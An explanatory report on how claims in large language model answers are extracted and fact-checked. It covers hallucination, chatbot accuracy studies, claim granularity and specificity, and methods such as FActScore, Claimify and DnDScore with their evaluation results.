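# Fact-checking large language models: choosing the unit of verification

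## What it takes to check a model's answer for factual errors

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them about medicine, law, history and the news. Their answers often mix true statements with false ones, and fact-checking means finding out which are which. This requires evidence, a person or program to judge the answer, and a prior decision about how much text to judge at once. It isn't useful to call a 300-word answer with one wrong date simply true or false, but a fragment taken from that answer may no longer contain enough information to check.

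### Why fluent text can be false

A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing among continuations that its training makes likely. Likely continuations are often true, because true statements about well-known things recur in the training text. But nothing in this process tests for truth, and the model still produces plausible text where its training text was thin, contradictory or out of date. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) trace factual errors to models favoring coherence and fluency over correctness. They use the standard term, hallucination, for text that reads well but is false or unsupported by outside evidence. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which gives the model better material, but it still writes the sentences in the same way.

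Older language models, which predicted each word from the few words before it, produced so much nonsense that their errors were easy to catch. A current model can write "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" in the same grammar and tone it would use for the correct answer, Riyadh, so a reader can't detect the error from the prose.

Readers also tend to miss what warning signs there are. The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people follow bad advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of errors and partly because they trust the system's judgement over their own. This finding covers automated systems in general, including chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people spot a false sentence in a chatbot's answer.

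### What current errors look like

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report, the independent British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact's staff wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions, then annotated the chatbots' repeated answers to them by hand. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

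It scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality is whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency is whether the answer admits uncertainty and cites good sources, and timeliness is whether the information is current. Consistency is whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the question. Civic responsibility means being balanced on questions that matter to a democracy and not amplifying misinformation.

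The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change to a policy or figure. Where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several chatbots answered as if a rule from one part of the UK applied everywhere. The chatbots were also inconsistent in citing sources, and in one case a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

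The 22 questions are more useful for showing what kinds of error chatbots make than how often they make them. (On frequency, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.) Some chatbot errors are plain falsehoods. Full Fact had earlier caught Grok describing video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Errors about dates and nations are harder to identify, because the sentence is often true of some time or place that the answer doesn't specify. For example, "Patients pay a charge for each prescription" is true in England but false in Scotland. Whether a checker catches this error depends on whether the claim they extract from the answer includes the country.

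### Truth about the world and agreement with a document

Factuality, in the sense that matters for the rest of this subject, is truth about the world. Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the model was supposed to work from, such as an article it had to summarise. (Alansari and Luqman use "faithfulness" more widely, so that it also takes in ignoring the user's instructions and contradicting oneself.)

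One of their examples shows the difference between being true and being faithful to a source document. Suppose the document names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and gives no dates. An answer that credits Charles Dickens is both false and unfaithful. An answer that credits Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 may well be true, but the date is unfaithful because nothing in the document supports it. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in the original is faithful but false.

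Faithfulness and factuality checks use much the same methods but take their evidence from different places. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and the model answers from them. The checker compares each claim only with those documents, so it tests faithfulness. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024) searched Google for evidence of whether claims were true. A factuality check is in effect a faithfulness check against documents that the checker has reason to trust, so any errors in those documents carry over into the check.

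### What a verdict means

Here, a claim is a statement from a model's answer that can be true or false and is judged as one unit. The verifier is the person, model or program that judges the claim against evidence, which can be documents, passages or database entries. The label the verifier gives the claim is the verdict.

The usual verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and they depend on entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, "Elizabeth II was queen of Canada from 1952 to 2022" entails "Elizabeth II was queen of Canada in 2021". A claim is supported when the evidence entails it and refuted when the evidence entails that it is false. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough evidence", which depends on the search as well as the claim, since a better search might have found evidence that settled it.

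Evidence often covers only part of a claim. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Elon Musk is the founder, CEO, and chief engineer of SpaceX", checked against a passage that mentions only that he is CEO. They label such claims as partially supported. One could also split the claim into three, so that the passage supports one and there isn't enough evidence for the other two. Wang and colleagues agree that a claim should in theory be atomic, meaning that it contains a single piece of information, but they call this notion subjective and keep the extra label because real claims often contain more.

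### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Most checkers of long answers follow a version of a procedure called "decompose-then-verify". *TriQua* (2026) credits FActScore, a scoring method from 2023, with pioneering it. The steps are to select what is checkable, split it into claims, make each claim stand alone, find evidence, judge, and combine the verdicts. Wang and colleagues illustrate these steps with an example. A user asks who the king of Canada is. The model answers that Canada is a constitutional monarchy "and as such, it does not have a king", and that Elizabeth II headed "the Republic of Canada" in 2021 and reigned over 15 other Commonwealth realms. It adds that she has been head of state for 20 years, is arguably the most popular monarch in Canadian history, and features in Canada's Walk of Fame.

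**Select.** This step removes the remark about popularity, which is an opinion, and the model's opening disclaimer about being an AI. Wang and colleagues also remove the statement that the Walk of Fame features many other prominent people, which is factual but not worth checking. They select after splitting, but other systems select first. The extraction prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, starts with selection and lets the model stop there and return "No verifiable claim".

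Splitting a sentence or answer into smaller claims is called decomposition. The sentence about the Republic of Canada yields three claims: that Canada is a republic, that its head in 2021 was Elizabeth II, and that she was queen of 15 realms other than Canada. Only the first is false, but a single verdict of "refuted" on the whole sentence would not show that. The problem is worse for a whole answer, where correct material obscures an isolated error, according to *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). Splitting also lets a person inspect the check claim by claim. However, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that aggressive splitting can strip away context. The checker in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* therefore keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may" attached to each claim,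 since removing them could change its meaning.

Splitting an answer into claims takes some interpretation. Wang and colleagues derive two different claims from the words "as such, it does not have a king". In their text, the claim is "Canada does not have a king", which was true in 2021 but became false when Charles III succeeded his mother in 2022. In their diagram, it is "Constitutional monarchies do not have a king", which is false at any date.

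**Each claim has to stand alone.** Nobody can look up "It does not have a king" without knowing what "it" is. Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, and it involves more than replacing pronouns. In "Queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms", for example, "other" has to be spelled out, either as 15 realms besides Canada or as 16 including Canada. Some systems decontextualise claims after splitting the answer into them, and others do both in one step. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* also includes "Cannot be decontextualized" as a possible result.

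To find evidence on each claim, Wang and colleagues had a model write search questions, ran them through Google and kept the five most relevant passages.

In the judging step, the verifier compares the claim with each passage and then gives one verdict. All five passages refuted the claim that Canada is a republic. For the claim that Elizabeth II had been head of state for 20 years, two passages refuted it, one partially supported it and two were irrelevant. All five passages for the Walk of Fame claim were irrelevant, so the initial verdict was "not enough evidence". After a further search, the last two claims were both judged false. The paper describes how to handle disagreement between good passages as an open question. Its approach is to weigh the reliability of the sources and look for more.

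**Combine.** Three of the seven claims worth checking in the example came out true. One summary of this result is factual precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports, which is about 43% here. Wang and colleagues then correct or delete the false claims and put the answer back together.

Doing all this by hand is slow. In the same study, annotating a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half on average, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. A purpose-built tool that automatically filled in intermediate results cut the time to between 15 and 30 minutes. That is still far too slow for the volume of text that chatbots produce, so models now do most of the splitting and judging, though they make errors at each step.

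### Three meanings of "level of abstraction"

People who discuss how to choose the unit of checking often talk about "levels", but they use the word in different ways. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reviews 17 papers on "layered" or "hierarchical" verification and sorts the meanings of these terms along five separate axes, only one of which is how finely the text is split. "Level of abstraction" is also ambiguous. It can refer to how much a claim contains, how precise it is, or what notation it is in, and changing any of these can change the verdict even though the facts are the same.

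The sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false, because she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911.

- **Granularity** is how much information one claim carries, from a single relation up to a whole answer. Split the sentence into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", and both claims are true. The error was in the pairing of prize and year, and neither half contains the pairing.
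- **Specificity** is how precise a claim is. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the early twentieth century" still joins a person, a prize and a time, so it is no smaller than the original, but it is vaguer, and it is true.
- **Form** is the notation: an ordinary sentence, a triple or a logical formula. A triple records a fact as subject, relation and object, here (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics). It has no slot for the year, so the evidence supports it, unless the checker attaches the year as a qualifier, an extra label that limits the triple.

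A formula such as Won(Curie, PhysicsPrize, 1911) can include the year, but it raises a different problem. Suppose the only evidence is Won(Curie, PhysicsPrize, 1903). Most people would say this refutes the original sentence. A logic program would return "not enough evidence", because nothing in the two formulas rules out winning twice. Adding a rule that nobody wins the physics prize twice would produce the expected verdict, but the rule is false, since John Bardeen won it in 1956 and 1972.

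## Choosing how large and how specific a claim should be

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked ChatGPT for short biographies, which averaged about 155 words, eight sentences and 35 separate pieces of information. A checker could give one verdict on the whole biography, one on each sentence or one on each piece of information, and each choice has arguments for it.

### Whole answers, sentences and smaller units

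Giving one verdict on the whole answer keeps all the context and avoids errors from splitting the text. This works for an answer that makes a single point, such as a name or a date, but works poorly for a biography, which makes many. Min and colleagues compare two texts, one with evidence for two thirds of its facts and the other with evidence for a tenth. Both score zero if a text passes only when the evidence supports everything in it.

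Sentences are easy to find, so two checkers will nearly always agree on how many there are. But ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A checker can fail a whole mixed sentence, which hides the correct part, or label it partially supported. Min and colleagues think this label may be subjective and lead annotators to disagree.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a scoring method that checks units often smaller than a sentence. Each unit describes a single event or state, together with the modifiers that identify it, such as its time and place. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, uses the same definition. Both would treat "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" as one claim, which the evidence refutes. *TriQua* points out the disadvantage that one wrong modifier fails the whole claim, including the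 part that was right.

Min and colleagues chose an even smaller unit, the atomic fact, which they define as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". Atomic facts show where an error is and allow partial credit, but they can weight things oddly. One model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in TV shows such as *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The sentence yielded eight atomic facts, and Wikipedia supported four: that she had been in various TV shows, that she had been in *ASAP*, what the letters stand for, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. Half the facts were therefore supported, although Wikipedia confirmed only one of the three appearances. *VERISCORE* also argues that FActScore's splitting method suits biographies and little else, and that it extracts everything, including statements that nobody could check.

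### Where the atomic fact came from

Min and colleagues compare their unit to the "summary content unit" in Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). The paper's Pyramid method uses these units to score a summary by how much of its content also appears in other people's summaries of the same documents. Annotators find the units by comparing the summaries.

In their example, four summaries mention two Libyans accused of the Lockerbie bombing. Three of them date the indictment to 1991, but the fourth does not. The annotators therefore recorded two units, the accusation with a weight of four and its date with a weight of three. The date unit consists only of the words "in 1991", so they labeled it "the indictment of the two Lockerbie suspects was in 1991" as a reminder of what the words meant in context.

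Nenkova and Passonneau deliberately defined the unit by its maximum size, a clause, rather than by its meaning, and left the rest to be settled by comparing summaries. This worked reasonably well. On one set of summaries, their agreement with each other was 0.81, on a scale where anything above 0.67 counts as good.

FActScore applies a similar unit to a single text. There is no second summary to show that the date can be separated from the accusation, so the boundary depends on whoever splits the text. In Min and colleagues' study, InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split the text into facts, and human annotators then revised them. The annotators split the facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they found them too small about twice as often as too large.

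### Whether a claim can be indivisible

Other researchers have looked for a firmer definition in the philosophy of Bertrand Russell. In his theory of logical atomism, an atomic fact is an individual's having some property, or a relation between individuals, and all other facts consist of these. (For Russell a fact is a condition of the world. What fact-checkers call an atomic fact is closer to what he called an atomic proposition, the statement of such a fact.)

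Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, follow Russell in defining an atomic claim as "an indivisible minimal fact" about a property or relation. They add that it should be worth verifying, make sense without its context and contain enough information to avoid ambiguity. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, combine Russell's approach with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats events as entities that can have properties. They split "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" into five claims: that he was born, that his birth occurred in Gongju, that it occurred in South Korea, that it occurred in 1967, and that Gongju is in South Korea.

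This works for Song because a person has only one birth. It fails for events that can happen more than once. In this kind of semantics, the false sentence about Marie Curie has the form

∃e [Win(e) ∧ Winner(e, Curie) ∧ Prize(e, Physics) ∧ Year(e, 1911)]

which means that there is some event e that was a win, by Curie, of the physics prize, in 1911. All four conditions have to hold of the same event. The two halves of the split sentence both come out true because each is true of a different event. Births and deaths therefore split safely, while prizes, jobs and marriages may not.

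Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give an example with the same problem: "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". They note that a checker could keep this as one claim or split it into three: that she was a medallist, that she won a medal at the European Championships, and that she won a medal in 1986. If she won her European medal in 1982 and a national one in 1986, all three claims are true but the original sentence is false.

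It is also unclear where splitting should stop. Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock by hand and turned his date of death, April 29, 1980, into three claims, including that he died on the 29th day of a month. The definition allows this claim because it is a property of an event, but hardly anyone would want to check it. Single words can be split too. "She is a widow" means that she married, her spouse died and she has not remarried, though it looks like one property of one person. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". The natural answer is two, but someone could count "tall" and "very tall" separately.

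Atomic claims can't always be logically independent of each other, even when they seem to have no parts. For example, a spot can't be both red all over and green all over, so "it is red" and "it is green" aren't independent. Ludwig Wittgenstein once held a view that required this kind of independence, and gave it up partly because of colours. Wanner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by requiring only that each claim be made in the original sentence.

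Zhang and colleagues' definition has a different weakness: its requirements conflict. A claim that makes sense on its own needs names, dates and conditions, and each of these adds information. Schmidt and colleagues describe the same conflict as one between independence and simplicity. I therefore don't see how "indivisible" can be a property of the sentence alone.

 

What counts as indivisible depends on how much meaning a checker is prepared to lose.

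### How far methods disagree

Wanner and colleagues ran several splitting methods on the same biographies of 500 people, written by 12 language models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, depending on the method. Gunjal and Durrett quote a range of 20.2 to 32.9, which leaves out the 43.5 from Wanner and colleagues' own Russellian method. On the Hitchcock sentence, the five methods that prompt a language model returned between five and eight claims, while the split by hand had 15.

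The worked examples in the prompt seem to affect what a checker counts as an "atomic" claim more than the instruction does. Two methods with different instructions but the same examples averaged 32.6 and 32.9 claims. The Russellian method used the same example sentences, split more finely by hand, and produced about a third more claims.

Average factual precision varied little with the number of claims a method produced. It was 33.0% for both the method with the fewest claims and the method with the most, and the highest average was 35.3%. The one outlier, at 24.1%, was a method based on grammatical parsing, which turned "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". Scores for a single model could still differ between methods. For GPT-4's biographies, they ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% among the methods that prompt a language model.

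Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that yields the most claims supported by the original sentence. This measure favours fine splitting by design, so it can't show that fine splitting is better. A high count also doesn't mean that the claims are separate. FActScore's method split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash into nine claims, several of which repeat an earlier claim and add a detail: he earned two degrees in mathematics, he earned them from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and he earned them there in 1948. If he had never earned the master's degree, that single error would make five of the nine claims false.

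Newer models haven't removed the variation. *TriQua* compares three methods that all use the same 2026 model. On biographies, they extracted similar numbers of claims, from 3,253 to 3,567. On 200 answers about a wider range of subjects, including psychology and virology, the counts ranged from 5,198 to 10,686. *VERISCORE*'s method produced the highest count even though it keeps modifiers attached, so a count depends on how much a method extracts as well as how finely it splits.

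People also disagree about how to split text into claims. Schmidt and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, with rules for pronouns, conditions and conjunctions. Agreement still varied widely among people, among models, and between the two, especially on how finely to split. Only three documents had two human annotators, so the result for people is tentative. But Zhang and colleagues' annotators, working on Chinese answers to open-ended questions, found about two atomic claims per factual sentence, less than half of Min and colleagues' 4.4. Differences between the texts may explain part of the gap.

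### One sentence about France, whole and in parts

*TriQua* uses this example, which we will assume is true: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The overseas departments, such as Réunion and Martinique, have more than two million inhabitants in total.

As one claim, it passes if a source gives the same number for the same year and the same territory. If any of these is wrong, the claim fails, and the verdict alone doesn't show which. A checker who wants smaller units might write:

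- France has a population of 64.5 million.
- France had a population of 64.5 million in 2026.
- France's population of 64.5 million excludes the overseas departments.

A source that gives the 2026 total for all of France, more than 66 million, refutes the first two claims, although the sentence they came from is true. It does not refute the third, but that claim has no year, so its verdict depends on the date of the document the search finds. If the number were wrong, all three claims would fail, and one error would count three times.

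Without the date, the sentence is vaguer. The original does entail that the population was 64.5 million at some time, but a verifier will probably read "has" as meaning now, or as meaning the year of the source. An answer that gave the wrong year could then pass, because the year is no longer in the sentence being checked. Removing the exclusion changes the claim to one about a larger territory, which the original doesn't entail. Words such as "only", "except" and "up to" are risky to remove for the same reason.

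Some recent systems use a working rule instead of looking for indivisible facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) allows each claim at most one independently verifiable assertion. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tells a model to split a conjunction when either part could get a different verdict, but to preserve dates, quantities, negation and the period the claim covers. Under this rule, "France is in Europe and had 64.5 million people in 2026" becomes two claims, and the date stays with the population. The rule is partly a convention, since a date can also be wrong when the rest of the claim is right. It is still easier to apply than "indivisible", because a checker can think through the possible verdicts case by case.

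### How specific a claim should be

A specific claim entails its vaguer versions. For example, if Mark Bils was born on December 1, 1958, then he was born in 1958. A vaguer version is therefore at least as likely to be true as the specific claim. This means that a model can raise its factual precision just by making vaguer claims, but those claims tell the reader less.

The Bils example comes from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), which uses "granularity" for what this report calls specificity. The researchers asked ChatGPT for Bils's birth date several times, and the answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. Every answer had the right year but the wrong date. A test that accepts only the full date would give the model no credit for the year.

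GRANOLA QA gives each question a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. It also gets an informativeness score of exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the match and λ sets how fast the score falls. With λ at about 0.69, each step down the list halves the score, so "Westcliff-on-Sea" gets 1, "Essex" 0.5 and "England" 0.25. A wrong answer or "I don't know" gets zero.

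Yona and colleagues tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2 on about 12,000 such questions. Accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models seldom gave any. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". With this method, accepting vaguer answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. On the smaller model, it cut wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36%. Instructing the model to decline questions it could not answer reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% under the sampling method.

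These are old models. Vaguer answers are also easier to guess, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian. The accuracy gain therefore overstates what the models knew, by an amount the study doesn't measure.

Later work applies the idea to claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims as less specific ones and finds the same trade-off between factuality and specificity on two sets of factual questions. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend the idea to long answers. Their system splits an answer into atomic claims and prompts the model to rate its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim. The system keeps the most specific version that meets a confidence threshold, and the model then reassembles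 the answer.

To measure how much information the reader loses this way, Goren and colleagues estimate how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. "Born in London" is more informative than "born in England" because fewer people fit it. Across five models and two benchmarks, making doubtful claims vaguer struck a better balance between avoiding errors and keeping information than deleting them did, by up to 35.61% on the study's summary measure. The researchers illustrate the point with an error from 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without "very first", the statement would have been true and still worth reading.

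A model writing an answer can choose to be vaguer, but a checker has to judge the answer as written. If the answer gives Bils's birth date as March 22, 1958 and the extracted claim says only 1958, the claim passes and the wrong day and month go unnoticed. If the claim keeps the full date and the evidence gives only the year, the right verdict is "not enough evidence", even though the year is correct. Splitting dates, as Wanner and colleagues do, helps in this case. With the year, month and day as separate claims, the checker can report that the evidence supports the year but doesn't settle the month or day.

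## Extracting claims from an answer without changing their meaning

The verifier judges the extracted claims, so if extraction changes a claim's meaning, the verdict no longer applies to the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes an extraction procedure called Claimify and a set of tests for comparing it with others.

### Claimify step by step

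Claimify takes a question and a model's answer and splits the answer into sentences. It then passes each sentence, with some of the sentences around it, through three prompts to a language model.

The first prompt tells the model to decide whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could settle. The model can keep the sentence, drop it, or rewrite it without the part that can't be checked. For example, it should remove only "iconic" from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". It should also remove advice, which can be hard to recognise. "Investing in renewable energy sources" is advice in a list of steps that businesses should take, but a factual claim in a list of things a company has done. Claimify gives the model only a few neighbouring sentences, so the line that introduces a long list may be missing.

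In the second prompt, the model checks for ambiguity. A word may refer to several things, as in "They will update the policy next year", or the grammar may allow two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. The model may choose a reading only if people who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on it. They probably would if the text mentioned that Company A builds solar panels and Company B cuts farms' water use. If the text only describes both companies as "environmental pioneers", readers probably wouldn't agree, so Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

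It does this even when other parts of the sentence are clear, so it misses some checkable errors. The loss is small, since the three models Metropolitansky and Larson tested gave this label to 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences.

It can also be unclear whose claim a sentence reports. Suppose an answer describes John as emphasizing the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, which a checker could look up, or the remark may be the writer's own interpretation.

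The third prompt splits the sentence and makes each claim stand alone. The model puts square brackets around anything it adds that the sentence only implied. If the question was about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". When a claim fails, a reader can then see whether the added words might be at fault.

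### How much context to add

In a claim such as "She won it in 1986", replacing the pronouns may not be enough, because several people can share a name. Gunjal and Durrett set two requirements for what they call a molecular fact. The first, decontextuality, is that the claim, read alone, must mean what it meant in the answer, with its people, places and events uniquely identified. The second is minimality, which means adding as little as possible to achieve this. They define it by the evidence. If M is the set of rewrites that meet the first requirement, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support rewrite m, the best rewrite is

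argmax over m in M of |E(m)|

or in words, the rewrite that the most documents would support. "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" is therefore better than "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957". An article about her medal may well not give her birthday, and a strict verifier would then fail a true claim about the medal.

Nobody can count these documents in practice, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the rule with two prompts. GPT-4 first states whether several people share the name and what kind of detail, such as profession or birth year, would tell them apart. It then adds that detail. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this relies on the model's memory, which may be wrong, and forces it to resolve ambiguities that the text leaves open.

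To measure how often added context makes a supported claim fail verification, Gunjal and Durrett started from 812 claims in ChatGPT answers. They split these into atomic facts and had a model rewrite the facts using either a restrictive prompt or a looser one. Some rewrites added a second fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. For these, a model wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but left out the second fact, in this case that the album is a compilation. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewrite, the addition had caused the failure. Gunjal and Durrett then reviewed these cases by hand, because some additions are necessary, such as "In the US" for the claim "All taxes must be paid by April 15".

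Unnecessary additions caused a wrong verdict for 1.7% of claims with the restrictive prompt and 9.6% with the looser one. For biographies with 35 claims each, that would be about one error in every two biographies with the restrictive prompt and three in each with the looser one. The articles were designed to expose the problem, so real evidence might produce fewer errors.

Adding too little was more common in a second test, on biographies of people who share a name. In a hand-checked sample of 25 claims, the restrictive prompt left 76% ambiguous, while the looser prompt left 28% ambiguous and added too much to 56%. Gunjal and Durrett's own method got 52% right, and its errors were split evenly between the two faults. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even a method designed to balance the two requirements often fails to meet both.

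*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the verifier the evidence and two versions of each claim, a small one to judge and a longer one that stands alone and provides context. Suppose a model writes of Quentin Tarantino, "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." One small claim is "He was a director", which is true. Rewritten to stand alone, it might become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. If the verifier had only this version, it would be unclear which part to judge. With both versions, the verifier judges only whether he was a director.

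Giving the verifier both the small claim and its rewrite can protect a true claim from a bad rewrite. For the claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, the rewrite added a real name that belongs to a different wrestler. The verifier rejected the rewrite alone but accepted the small claim when it had both.

In biographies written by 12 language models, the verifier judged an average of 35.9% of claims supported when it saw only the small claims, 47.7% when it saw only the rewrites, and 51.6% when it saw both. Nearly all the verdicts that changed between the first and last settings went from unsupported to supported. Wanner and colleagues didn't compare these verdicts with human ones, so the new verdicts may be more accurate or just more lenient. One of their examples suggests leniency, because the verifier, shown only the rewrite, accepted that Prince Daniel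 of Sweden is a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, when he is his brother-in-law.

### Common extraction errors

The most familiar error is omitting context. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, an answer reports that John Smith defended government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim seems complete, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare. The verifier would then reject the claim even though the answer was right about the podcast.

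A fact-checker can reach the right verdict on an ambiguous claim for the wrong reason. If an answer describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, a fact-checker could mark the extracted claim "Miller has been described as an architect" as supported because of a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

Over-splitting produces claims that nobody would dispute. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* gives the example "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", from FActScore's prompt. Such claims add searches and verifier calls. They also raise factual precision because they are nearly always true.

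Splitting a sentence into claims can also change its meaning. *CREDENCE* reports that FActScore's prompt turned a sentence about what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believed. CREDENCE's own prompt has a similar problem, because it tells the model to split "A because B" into A and B. In the paper's example, "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" becomes one claim about the crash and one about the website. Both could be true even if the crash didn't cause the outage. The paper notes that the second claim has lost its time but doesn't mention the missing causal link.

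A model may correct an error in the answer while extracting claims from it. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, warns of a model that replaces a false birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty with a true one. The corrected claim then passes the fact-check, and the error in the answer goes unreported.

An extractor can invent plausible content. One method that Wanner and colleagues tested took a sentence about Liam Neeson gaining recognition in the mid-1990s for *Schindler's List* and extracted the claim that his recognition came after the film's release. That may be true, but the sentence didn't state it. If the claim turned out to be false, the checker would count the extractor's error against the answer.

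### How to test extracted claims

The Claimify paper tests extracted claims for three things. The first is whether the source text entails each claim. This catches invented content but not every omission. Both halves of the split sentence about Marie Curie pass, for example, because the original entails each of them.

The second test is coverage. A model lists the pieces of information in a sentence, marks each as checkable or not, and looks for it in the claims. Suppose an extractor turns the sentence about the flag into "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". It has included the uncheckable claim that the flag is iconic but left out the numbers of stars and stripes. An older kind of test, which checks only whether the extractor noticed that the sentence contained a factual claim, would still give it a perfect score.

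The third test is whether a claim can stand alone. People disagree about how much context is enough, so Metropolitansky and Larson check whether adding context changes the verdict. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker searches for evidence for both versions. If only one version passes, the missing context mattered and the claim fails the test. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount in George W. Bush's favour can stand alone without the court's name, because any search will find the US Supreme Court. A claim also fails if both versions pass but the evidence for the short one doesn't support the full one, as with the two Millers.

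The tests used 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators had labeled the 6,490 sentences in these answers and found factual claims in 63% of them. The comparison included *VERISCORE*'s extractor, *DnDScore*'s extractor, and SAFE, which adds a rewriting step to FActScore's splitting. Coverage in the table is a macro-F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included information and gives equal weight to checkable and uncheckable content. The last column gives the share of claims that passed the test for standing alone, with Google as the search engine.

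| Extractor | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed | Coverage | Stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| *VERISCORE* | 7,420 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| *DnDScore* | 27,717 | 89.1% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

*VERISCORE*'s extractor was as faithful as Claimify, but its claims covered only 56% of the checkable information, compared with 88% for Claimify. The extractors from SAFE and *DnDScore* extracted something from nearly every sentence, including more than 93% of those that contained no factual claim.

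Claimify leads the other extractors by only about two points in producing claims that can stand alone. When claims were checked using Google, 11.5% of Claimify's claims received a different verdict from their fuller versions, so missing context is a common problem even for the best of these extractors.

Removing only Claimify's first prompt lowered coverage from 83.7% to 54.4%, and removing only its ambiguity prompt lowered it to 75.9%. Neither change made a significant difference to how many claims could stand alone, which is surprising for the ambiguity prompt. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it to future work to measure how accurately that prompt detects ambiguity.

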